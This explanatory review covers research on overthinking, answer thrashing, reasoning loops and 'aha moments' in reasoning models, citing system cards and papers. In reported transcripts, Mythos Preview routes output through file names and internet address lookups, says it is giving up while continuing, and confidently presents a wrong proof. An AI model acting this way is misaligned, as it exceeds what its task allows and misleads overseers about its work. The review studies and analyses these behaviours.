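The third task was logic puzzles in which the model uses clues to work out who has which property. In the natural setup, longer responses were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. When the experimenters set the budget, the results were mixed, and Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse, then recovered.

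Gema and colleagues built most of these tasks to provoke failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that more reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Software agents that deliberate instead of acting

An agent is a model that works by taking actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and reading the result of each one. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) say an agent is overthinking when it relies on its predictions although it could act and check the result. They describe three forms: planning at length while doing little, taking a series of actions that depend on one another without waiting for results, and giving up because the agent predicts failure.

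The group ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and recorded about 4,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 attempts. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and conventional models 2.2. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the share of bugs fixed of about 7.9 percentage points among reasoning models and about 15.9 among conventional models.

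Some of this relation is built into the score, because an agent that gives up without testing its fix gets a high overthinking score and is also likely to have failed. Hard bugs may also cause both confused behavior and failure. A second experiment controls for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same bug. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of bugs in single attempts. When the researchers ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%. The score therefore helps pick the better attempt, but this doesn't show that deliberation made the other one fail.

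Overthinking in this sense is different from writing too much. At high effort, o1 used more reasoning tokens than at lower effort but had a slightly lower overthinking score (2.4 against 2.8), and it fixed 29.1% of the bugs. The format of its actions mattered more. When o1 at high effort used OpenAI's built-in format for calling tools instead of plain text, it fixed 47.7% and its score fell to 1.05. At least some of the apparent overthinking may therefore have come from an awkward interface.

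### Wrong attempts after a right one on easy puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined the complete solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning traces while solving puzzles. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A program checked every move. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored incorrect ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, later solutions tended to be less accurate, or accuracy fluctuated. With five to seven disks, accuracy improved slightly as the trace went on.

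This finding is more about wasted effort than about losing correct answers, because a model can make a wrong attempt late in a trace and still give the right final answer. The prompt may also have contributed to the wasted effort by telling the model to write out the full list of moves for every solution it considered.

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), concerns the hard puzzles. It pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and argued that models cut long Tower of Hanoi answers short because of real or perceived output limits. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the river-crossing analysis to solvable cases, but replied that mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi came long before any limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) found support for both sides with Gemini 2.5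 Pro. The model solved river crossings with 100 pairs of people when a solution existed, but struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. This dispute doesn't affect the finding on easy puzzles.

### Results from newer models

The experiments that tracked a model's answer through its reasoning trace used open-weight models. The newest commercial models in the study by Gema and colleagues were Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. For later commercial models, the evidence comes from changing the reasoning setting and scoring the final answer. These tests can show whether reasoning helps overall, but not how many right answers a model reached and then abandoned.

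*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at the highest setting. But scores fell when Claude Opus 4.6 moved up to maximum effort and when Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash moved up to high effort. The drops for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were small, since their scores varied by no more than 0.024 across all settings.

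Reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 from 48.9% to 60.6% on *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations. GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model also gained at least 7 points. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 4 billion parameters, did worse with reasoning.

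## "Answer thrashing" in Claude and traces that loop

Outsiders can't see the raw traces of Claude models, but Anthropic can, and it sometimes publishes excerpts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, describes a behavior it calls "answer thrashing". The model works out one answer, writes a different one, notices the mistake, and makes it again. Its reasoning keeps returning to the right answer while it still writes the wrong one, unlike in harmful overthinking, where further reasoning leads a model away from a right answer.

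### The triangle problem

The published example is a geometry problem about the area $S$ of a triangle. The model reaches $-\frac{1}{2}S=-12$. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives $S=24$, but the model writes 48. It repeats the calculation, gets 24, and gives 48 as its final answer. After several more rounds it writes "AAGGH. I keep writing 48", and later "OK I think a demon has possessed me". The response ends with a correct line of algebra that gives 24, followed by a boxed answer of 48.

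The word "wait" does not appear in the published excerpt, so a search for it would miss one of the clearest cases of self-correction on record. The check is real and gives the right result every time, but it doesn't determine what the model writes as its answer.

Anthropic found the behavior while reviewing training transcripts and had also seen it in Claude Opus 4.5. It did not observe this kind of distressed text in ordinary use during the pilot, and expected it to be rare outside training.

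### How a wrong answer key can cause the conflict

In many of the cases, the problem's answer key was wrong. For the triangle problem, training rewarded the model more for answering 48 than for answering 24.

Anthropic may use a different algorithm, but GRPO shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the problem. Fifteen end in 24 and earn 0, and one ends in 48 and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the advantages are:

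- about +3.87 for the attempt that ends in 48
- about −0.26 for each attempt that ends in 24

Training then pushes the model strongly toward the one wrong attempt and slightly away from each of the others. But the model is still rewarded for ordinary algebra on thousands of other problems, so it doesn't forget how to do it. The easiest way to earn the reward here is probably to memorize 48 as the answer to this problem. Anthropic explains the thrashing in much the same way, as a conflict between a memorized answer and correct reasoning.

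Two methods of examining the model's internal activity support this explanation. An attribution graph traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a concept. Anthropic's graph led from the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle, a tool that describes internal activity in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" from a token in the problem statement.

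The internal analysis is much better evidence of a conflict than the outbursts, because it shows the wrong answer in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began. The written doubt in this trace therefore followed a real conflict but did not resolve it. The analysis covers one transcript, though, and an oracle's description can be wrong. A more direct test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then answers 24.

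The wrong answer key may also have encouraged the thrashing itself. If training rewarded only the final answer, it would have reinforced the model's objections along with the answer 48.

### Variable names and other memorized sequences

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model also thrashed on other things, such as variable names in code, so wrong answer keys don't explain every case. The company now thinks that memorized sequences of any kind can cause the behavior.

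The two examples in that card are images. According to the online summary *Answer Thrashing*, one shows the model trying to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly producing "UseFieldNameByDefault", with the comment "I literally cannot help myself". The other shows the model repeatedly writing 81.0 although it has worked out that the answer is 405 or 810.

The variable names make the memorization account more general but also harder to test. With the triangle, Anthropic could identify a specific wrong label and a specific feature. But a model has seen so many code sequences that it's easy to suppose after the fact that it had memorized the one it got stuck on.

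Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. That is about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and does its task, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty result, such as an empty list.

The triangle transcript was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show that noticing the error never helps. Most of the Mythos Preview traces ended well, though the card doesn't establish whether the model's objections helped it recover or whether it just happened to write the right word in the end.

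### What the emotion-related features measured

Anthropic also found internal features related to emotion in Opus 4.6 using sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into features. Researchers interpret a feature partly by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

A feature representing panic and anxiety was active in cases of answer thrashing, but also in many other long traces that contained no expressed distress. Anthropic estimates that, excluding spurious activations, it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, roughly 15 times the implied rate of thrashing in Opus 4.6. So even if the feature was active in every case of thrashing, more than nine in ten of the episodes where it was active involved something else. These are rough estimates from two different cards, but the gap is large enough that the feature alone can't identify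 thrashing.

A second feature, related to self-deprecating remarks about one's own slips, was active in many thrashing transcripts. A third, related to frustration, was active in some of them and also when the model got stuck on a hard problem. In one such case, the model tried to evaluate an integral $I$ and kept arriving at $I=I$. It wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then called the integral's symmetry amazing. The frustration feature was active, but the text reads at least partly as delight, so the feature's name only approximately describes what is going on.

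Anthropic measured how representations of emotion concepts in Mythos Preview changed over time, averaging across 40 examples of thrashing. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Those of "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern.

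The timing is informative because it ties the change to the error and its resolution. An average over 40 examples is also stronger evidence than one dramatic transcript. But a model that is about to write an angry sentence needs some internal representation of anger, just as it would when writing dialogue for an angry character in a novel. The measurements therefore show that emotion concepts were active in a consistent pattern, but not that the model felt anything.

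In interviews that Anthropic conducted before releasing Opus 4.6, the model suggested that answer thrashing was an unusually plausible candidate for a negative experience. One instance argued that suffering would make sense where a system computes one thing and something compels it to do another. This argument can be assessed on its merits whoever makes it, but it is weak evidence about what happened inside the model during training. Anthropic had also shown some of the interviewed instances a draft of the card or the constitution it wrote for Claude, so the comment may partly restate Anthropic's description. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude at all.

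### Repeated changes of mind in later Claude models

The system cards for later models measure a broader behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) tracks "sustained uncertainty", in which the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times in one transcript. The card has no separate section on answer thrashing.

This was far more common than thrashing. In Opus 5 it never exceeded 4% of the sampled training transcripts, while in the earlier Opus 4.8 it exceeded 10% early in post-training, the phase after the base model is complete. Strongly expressed distress was much rarer, peaking at 0.2% in Opus 5, higher than in Opus 4.8 but below the 0.4% in Mythos 5.

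In one example, Opus 5 works on a probability problem with two defensible interpretations, one giving 1/3 and the other 2/5. It switches between the answers 30 times before settling on one. A judge gave the transcript the highest score for distress.

The outbursts look much like those in the triangle transcript, where the algebra had already settled the answer and the model only had to write it down. In the probability problem, however, both calculations may be correct, and repeating them can't show which interpretation the problem's author intended. It would have been more useful to state the ambiguity and pick an interpretation, which the model could have done after its first change of mind instead of its thirtieth.

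Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model had the lowest rate of sustained uncertainty of those compared. Responses with high uncertainty and repeated reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress, though hard problems may cause both. Anthropic attributes only about 1% of the distress to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify. This breakdown covers distressed text in general, so it doesn't show how much faulty training problems contribute to answer thrashing.

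These figures don't show whether thrashing in the narrow sense has disappeared, because a count of answer reversals also includes ordinary indecision and would miss a case involving variable names. The successor models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in their card's welfare assessment, which suggests no dramatic change but doesn't settle the question.

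### Loops without a memorized answer

A model can also get stuck when no memorized answer competes with its reasoning. Anthropic describes a transcript in which Mythos Preview had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, trying increasingly unusual workarounds such as writing the output into file names or sending it through internet address lookups. The representation of "frustrated" peaked during the early attempts, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose at the end as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

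Retrying a failed command is sensible at first, because many failures are temporary. The loop became unreasonable only because the model gave too little weight to hundreds of identical failures. If the model had checked its own reasoning better, it might have reported the problem much sooner, though the tool would still have been broken.

In another transcript, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved as stated, even though it noticed early on that the problem was underspecified. It wrote that it was giving up, but carried on. Eventually it set the free variables to zero, which reduced the problem to a trivial case, and went over this approach 56 times. It then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

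The "desperate" representation rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled on the trivial case. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose toward the end, although the proof was wrong. These representations seem to have followed how well the attempt appeared to be going, which was a poor guide to whether the proof was correct. The model's written statements were no more reliable, since it wrote that it was giving up long before it stopped.

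### Repetition and temperature

The simplest loops repeat the same or nearly the same text until the response reaches its length limit. Language models tend to continue patterns already in their input, so each repetition can make another more likely.

How often the model escapes depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

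$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A low temperature favors whatever was already most likely. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the top candidate.

In an invented example, a model has just finished a paragraph and, at temperature 1, has a 60% chance of repeating it rather than moving on. Each repeated copy in the input raises that chance, first to 70%, then to 80%, 90% and 95%.

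| Temperature | Chance of the first repetition | Chance of five repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 57% | 18% |
| 1 | 60% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% |

A modest initial preference for repeating therefore makes a loop certain at the lowest temperature. This may be why many of OLMo-3's responses hit the length limit when Kou and colleagues made sampling less random.

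Raising the temperature makes the model more likely to escape the loop, but it leaves the underlying preference in place, so the model may still repeat itself a few times before moving on. It also adds randomness where none is wanted. A wrong digit with a 1% chance at temperature 1 would have about a 4.5% chance at temperature 1.5, which is a serious problem in a long calculation.

Training can change the preference itself, as in the Countdown experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the model soon learned to stop in time.

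Answer thrashing is harder to fix with either method. A higher temperature might let the model write 24 by chance, but the link between the problem and 48 would remain and could cause the same conflict next time. Further training with a wrong answer key strengthens that link. Correcting the key would remove the cause in the triangle problem, but it wouldn't help with a memorized variable name.

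## A million traces searched for useful changes of mind

Anthropic published its transcripts of thrashing and looping because something had gone wrong in them, so they can't show what a change of mind usually does. That requires a large sample that wasn't selected for dramatic cases. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) collected just over a million traces to test the idea, dating back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that reinforcement learning produces useful "aha moments". They conclude that changes of strategy are rare and seldom improve accuracy, but that prompting a model to reconsider can help.

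### Three conditions for an "aha moment"

The definition applies to a problem and a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved partway through training. Let $S=1$ mean that a trace contains a change of strategy, and let $P_k(\text{right})$ be the share of traces from checkpoint $k$ that reach the right answer. An aha moment occurs at checkpoint $k$ if three conditions hold:

1. The model failed before: $P_i(\text{right})<\delta_1$ at every earlier checkpoint $i$.
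2. It rarely changed strategy before: $P_i(S=1)<\delta_2$ at every earlier checkpoint $i$.
3. Traces with a change now do better than traces overall: $P_k(\text{right}\mid S=1)-P_k(\text{right})>\delta_3$.

The default value of all three thresholds is 1/8, and the model writes eight traces per problem at each checkpoint. Here are two invented problems at the third checkpoint:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
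|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the two earlier checkpoints | 0 of 8, 0 of 8 | 0 of 8, 0 of 8 |
| Changes of strategy at those checkpoints | 0 of 8, 0 of 8 | 0 of 8, 0 of 8 |
| Right answers now | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Changes of strategy now | 2, both right | 2, one right |
| Gain | 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 | 1/2 − 4/8 = 0 |
| Aha moment? | Yes | No |

On problem B, the model has started to change strategy and find the answer, but traces in which it changes strategy are no more accurate than the rest.

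This definition matches the everyday idea of insight fairly well, but it also nearly guarantees that aha moments will be rare. With these thresholds, a problem can't have an aha moment if any trace from an earlier checkpoint contains a right answer or a change of strategy. In one set of mathematics traces, about 2.2% contained a change. If changes were equally likely on every problem, fewer than 4% of problems would reach the twentieth checkpoint without one in the 152 earlier traces.

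On a conference poster, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report that their smallest model met the definition in 0.45% of problem-checkpoint pairs under the strictest thresholds they tried, and in 2.80% under the loosest.

Some of these events may still be coincidences. In all five mathematics examples in the paper's appendix, one of the eight traces contained a change, and only that trace was right. If one trace is right and one contains a change, they will be the same trace one time in eight by chance. In one of these examples, the model calculates an angle of −40°, writes that an angle should be positive, and answers 40°. The answer counts as right, but changing the sign doesn't fix whatever went wrong in the calculation.

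### Models, tasks and labels

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which the researchers trained with GRPO on three separate tasks:

- cryptic crossword clues, where the solver has to see through a misleading surface meaning
- mathematics, tested on MATH-500
- Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car

They saved 20 checkpoints, one every 50 training steps, and sampled eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics only, and tested 10 checkpoints of each.

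None of the models improved much. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 31% to 35%, Qwen2.5-7B from 61.6% to 66.4%, and Llama from 40.2% to 48.4%. Qwen2.5-1.5B also rose from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, and it solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles at any stage. If useful changes of strategy develop mainly in models that improve a lot through reinforcement learning, these training runs were unlikely to produce them.

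To find the changes, a program first searched each trace for a verbal cue, such as "wait", "actually", "instead" or "contradiction". GPT-4o then judged whether the text revised the earlier plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. Traces without a cue counted as unchanged, as did those for which GPT-4o's judgment was uncertain.

The resulting rate is much lower than a count of "wait" would give, because a "wait" that only confirms a result doesn't qualify. The instructions for human raters also excluded small arithmetic fixes. A change of plan without a cue doesn't qualify either, though human raters found no such change in 100 traces they checked.

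GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human raters on 18 of 20 traces. The raters agreed less with one another (average kappa 0.42), so what counts as a change of strategy is partly a matter of opinion.

### How often strategies changed, and with what result

Changes of strategy appeared in 6.31% of all traces. On most tasks, traces with a change were much less accurate than the others:

| Model and task | Traces with a change | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
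|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The figures for the three trained models imply that about 70% of all the changes came from Rush Hour, a task the model failed almost every time whatever it did. Without that task, the overall rate would be about 2.8%.

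Crosswords are the exception, but the evidence for a benefit is weak. When the researchers compared traces on the same clue, the advantage shrank from 10.5 percentage points to 3.3, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Another of their tables, based on the same number of traces, shows a disadvantage of 6.2 points.

The crossword prompt also includes an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check fails. In its worked example, a first attempt at the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" fails and a second gives INSOLE. The same clue appears among the test examples in the appendix, where the model's "change of mind" repeats the prompt's solution almost word for word. Such copying could account for some of the apparent benefit.

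Changes of strategy did not become useful later in training. The researchers also measured each trace's uncertainty by its average next-token entropy. On mathematics, among the most uncertain fifth of traces, those with a change were 7.4 points less accurate than those without, a gap that could not be distinguished from zero after controls. Among the other four-fifths, the gap was 22.9 points. So a change was a weaker sign of failure when the model was uncertain, but traces with one were still no more accurate than the rest.

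### Comparing traces on the same problem

Hard problems could explain much of the gap in accuracy, because they tend to produce both more changes of mind and more wrong answers. To account for this, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro used a regression that gives each problem its own baseline, which in effect compares traces with and without a change of mind on the same problem.

This removed more than half of the gap on mathematics. The gap fell from 18.4 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. When the researchers analyzed the small model's three lower temperatures separately, gaps of 19 to 24 points shrank to about one point or less. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the pooled 8.3, but all of them show that much of the original gap came from problem difficulty.

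The regression can't remove differences between traces on the same problem. A model that has started badly has more reason to change its plan than one that has started well. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes 100 traces on one problem:

- 90 start with a good method and keep it, and 80 of these are right.
- 5 start with a bad method and keep it, and none are right.
- 5 start with a bad method and switch, and 2 are right.

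Traces with a change are right 40% of the time, compared with 84% (80 of 95) for traces without one. Changes look very harmful, even though they were the only way to rescue a trace that had started badly. A regression with a baseline for each problem would not correct this, because all 100 traces are on the same problem. The remaining gap of 5 to 8 points is therefore compatible with changes that hurt, do nothing or help.

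The length limit may add to the gap. The mathematics prompt sets a hard cap of 750 tokens, and the training runs used the same limit. A model that spends 400 tokens on a failed method has only 350 left for a better one, so it may run out of tokens even when it was right to switch.

The limit could also explain DeepSeek-R1's poor results. Chen and colleagues measured R1 at 96.4% on MATH-500, with an average of 2,704 tokens per response. Here it scored only 54.3% even on traces without a change. The appendix specifies no separate limit for R1, and if the 750-token cap applied, it would have cut off many of R1's traces. Strict answer matching could also have lowered the score. Either way, this test is weak evidence of how R1 behaves when it has enough tokens to reason. It is also unclear how often R1 changed strategy, since the main text gives a rate of at most 0.25% and the tables about 5%.

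Long traces almost always go back over earlier work. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems, averaging about 9,000 words each. The model itself scored each line for how strongly the line reconsidered earlier work. In 93–96% of the correct traces and nearly all of the wrong ones, at least one line passed a moderate threshold. This definition is broader than a change of strategy and the problems are harder, but the gap is large enough to show that the 6.31% figure doesn't apply to reasoning models in general.

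The timing of reconsideration was more informative than its presence. On AIME 2024, the first clear reconsideration typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, reconsideration appeared in 4–5% of lines in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. This suggests that early repairs are normal in successful reasoning, while repeated doubt near the end is a sign of trouble. Like the recomputation that Lee and colleagues counted, the late doubt may result from the failure rather than cause it.

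### A forced second attempt

For a more direct test, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had the model answer each problem, then queried it again with the same settings and an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The model makes a complete second attempt, unlike when "Wait" is added within a single trace.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Its accuracy on crosswords rose only 0.45 points, with 5,380 answers improving and 5,004 getting worse. Its accuracy on Rush Hour barely changed.

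The counts also show how often the second attempt fixed a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one:

| Model, on mathematics | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The small model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to fix a wrong one. It gained accuracy only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with more than about half its answers right would have lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B had better rates and gained accuracy even though it started higher, while Llama lost 4.2 points.

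Starting accuracy also explains most of the apparent effect of uncertainty. The second attempt raised accuracy by 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics attempts and by 5.8 points on the rest, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro take as evidence that reconsideration works best under uncertainty. But first attempts were right only 19.7% of the time in the uncertain group, compared with 35.9% in the rest. If the second attempt fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates in both groups, the gains would be about 14 and 7 points, close to the actual gains.

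Their regression supports the same conclusion. With controls for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty barely predicted success on the second attempt. But it was a strong predictor in a smaller test with three other wordings and 500 pairs each, so the question isn't fully settled. Uncertainty may still help show when a second attempt is worthwhile, because uncertain answers are more often wrong.

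The experiment also lacks a second attempt without the added sentence. Random variation alone would change many answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong, though it should not raise average accuracy. A second attempt gets a new token budget, which could help if the model can build on an unfinished first attempt. Comparing "Wait, we need to reconsider" with a neutral instruction to continue would show how much the wording contributes.

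### First and last answers in the same trace

Another approach is to compare the first answer in a trace with the last. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven recent models and 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. Such puzzles lend themselves to reinterpretation. The paper reports 0.53 aha moments per rebus puzzle, 0.32 per AIME 2024 problem and only 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. MATH-500 is therefore a poor place to look for useful changes of mind, yet most of the evidence against them comes from it.

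In all eleven models, last answers were more accurate than first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that wrote very long traces, corrected 11.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the rates were 22.8% and 5.9%, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%.

Each trace is compared with itself, so neither a hard puzzle nor a bad start can create a false gap. However, the comparison covers only traces whose first and last answers were both readable. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, 86.4% of these traces ended in a right answer, although the model solved only 41.2% of all the puzzles. The gains also include any change of answer, whether or not a sudden new idea caused it.

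Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the traces that explicitly identified a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. To test whether the earlier reasoning was hindering the models, Guo and colleagues restarted two Qwen models from such a conflict, with and without that reasoning.

Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer much less often (25% of the time instead of 56.7%) but found the right one only slightly more often (18.3% instead of 10%). Qwen 3.8 Max showed a similar pattern. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors in cases where a model had been right.

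### Uncertainty, difficulty and "reasoning collapse"

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a more favorable view of aha moments in *Understanding Aha Moments*. They compared four models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces with four conventional Qwen and Llama models of similar size. The tasks were Countdown and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who is lying. Puzzles with more numbers or more people were harder.

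The fine-tuned models often began sentences with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", while the conventional ones more often used words such as "First" and "Determine". To measure the difference, Yang and colleagues separately added up the probabilities of conversational words ($P_A$) and plain reasoning words ($P_R$) at the start of each sentence, then calculated $\log(P_A/P_R)$. If the totals are 30% and 10%, the result is about 1.1. A negative result means plain reasoning words are more likely. The average rose with difficulty in both kinds of model but became positive only in the fine-tuned ones.

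Reflective sentences also tended to have lower probabilities than sentences that restated the puzzle, which Yang and colleagues interpret as greater uncertainty. In the fine-tuned models, this uncertainty increased with difficulty on Countdown but decreased on knights and knaves, perhaps because the models restated more of the given facts.

This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the mathematics results of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, where traces with higher average entropy were less likely to contain a change of strategy. Their study measured whole traces, while this finding is about single sentences. A short "Hmm" can have high entropy in a trace with low average entropy, and it need not lead to a change of strategy.

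A model undergoes "reasoning collapse" when it starts mixing languages, repeats the same text, or goes around the same line of reasoning until it runs out of room. In 200 test samples at each level of difficulty, the fine-tuned models almost never mixed languages or repeated a line of reasoning. But they repeated text more often than the conventional models on easy puzzles, and did better only on harder ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the extra repetition to overthinking.

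They credit aha moments with preventing collapse, but their experiment compares whole models, and fine-tuning on R1's traces teaches a model much more than the use of "Wait". Comparing traces with and without reflection from the same model would better test whether reflection prevents collapse.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuned models process easy problems as if they were harder and hard ones as if they were easier. They grouped the models' internal activity by problem difficulty and measured how well the groups separated at each layer, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap. The score rose from −0.010 to 0.010 across the layers of a conventional 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.007 to −0.045 in its fine-tuned counterpart. All of these values are close to zero, so both models barely separated problems by difficulty, and the result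 is weak support for an explanation of overthinking.

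## Removing "Wait" and inserting it

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro mostly compared traces that contained a change of mind with traces that didn't, so a bad start could always explain the difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the word itself. Some have stopped models from writing "Wait" to see whether accuracy falls. Others have added it where the model had not written it, to see whether accuracy rises.

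### How to ban a word

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To ban a token, a program replaces its score with minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the token gets a probability of zero, and the others share what it had. Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three words:

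| Word | Score | Probability | Score with ban | Probability with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 66.5% | −∞ | 0% |
| So | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 73.1% |
| The | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 26.9% |

Banning "Wait" leaves "So" 2.7 times as likely as "The". It also doesn't remove whatever made "Wait" likely, so the model may continue with "So let me check that" instead.

A model's vocabulary contains several versions of "wait", with and without a capital or a leading space, and each needs its own ban. If a word spans several tokens, the program can ban the last one whenever the earlier ones have just appeared, so the model has to finish the word in some other way.

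### NoWait

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a method called NoWait, which bans 17 words that were common in QwQ-32B's traces on AIME 2025. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe" and "verify", as well as more general words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". They set the scores of these words so low that the model practically never produces them.

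They tested the ban on ten benchmarks: four text, four image and two video. They report in their summary that traces were up to 27–51% shorter, depending on the model. The detailed results show reductions of 13–31% on mathematics in the three main text models and 20–60% on images and video.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the ban. Wang and colleagues class the first three models as trained by reinforcement learning and the other four as distilled, meaning fine-tuned on another model's output:

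| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 |
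| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 |

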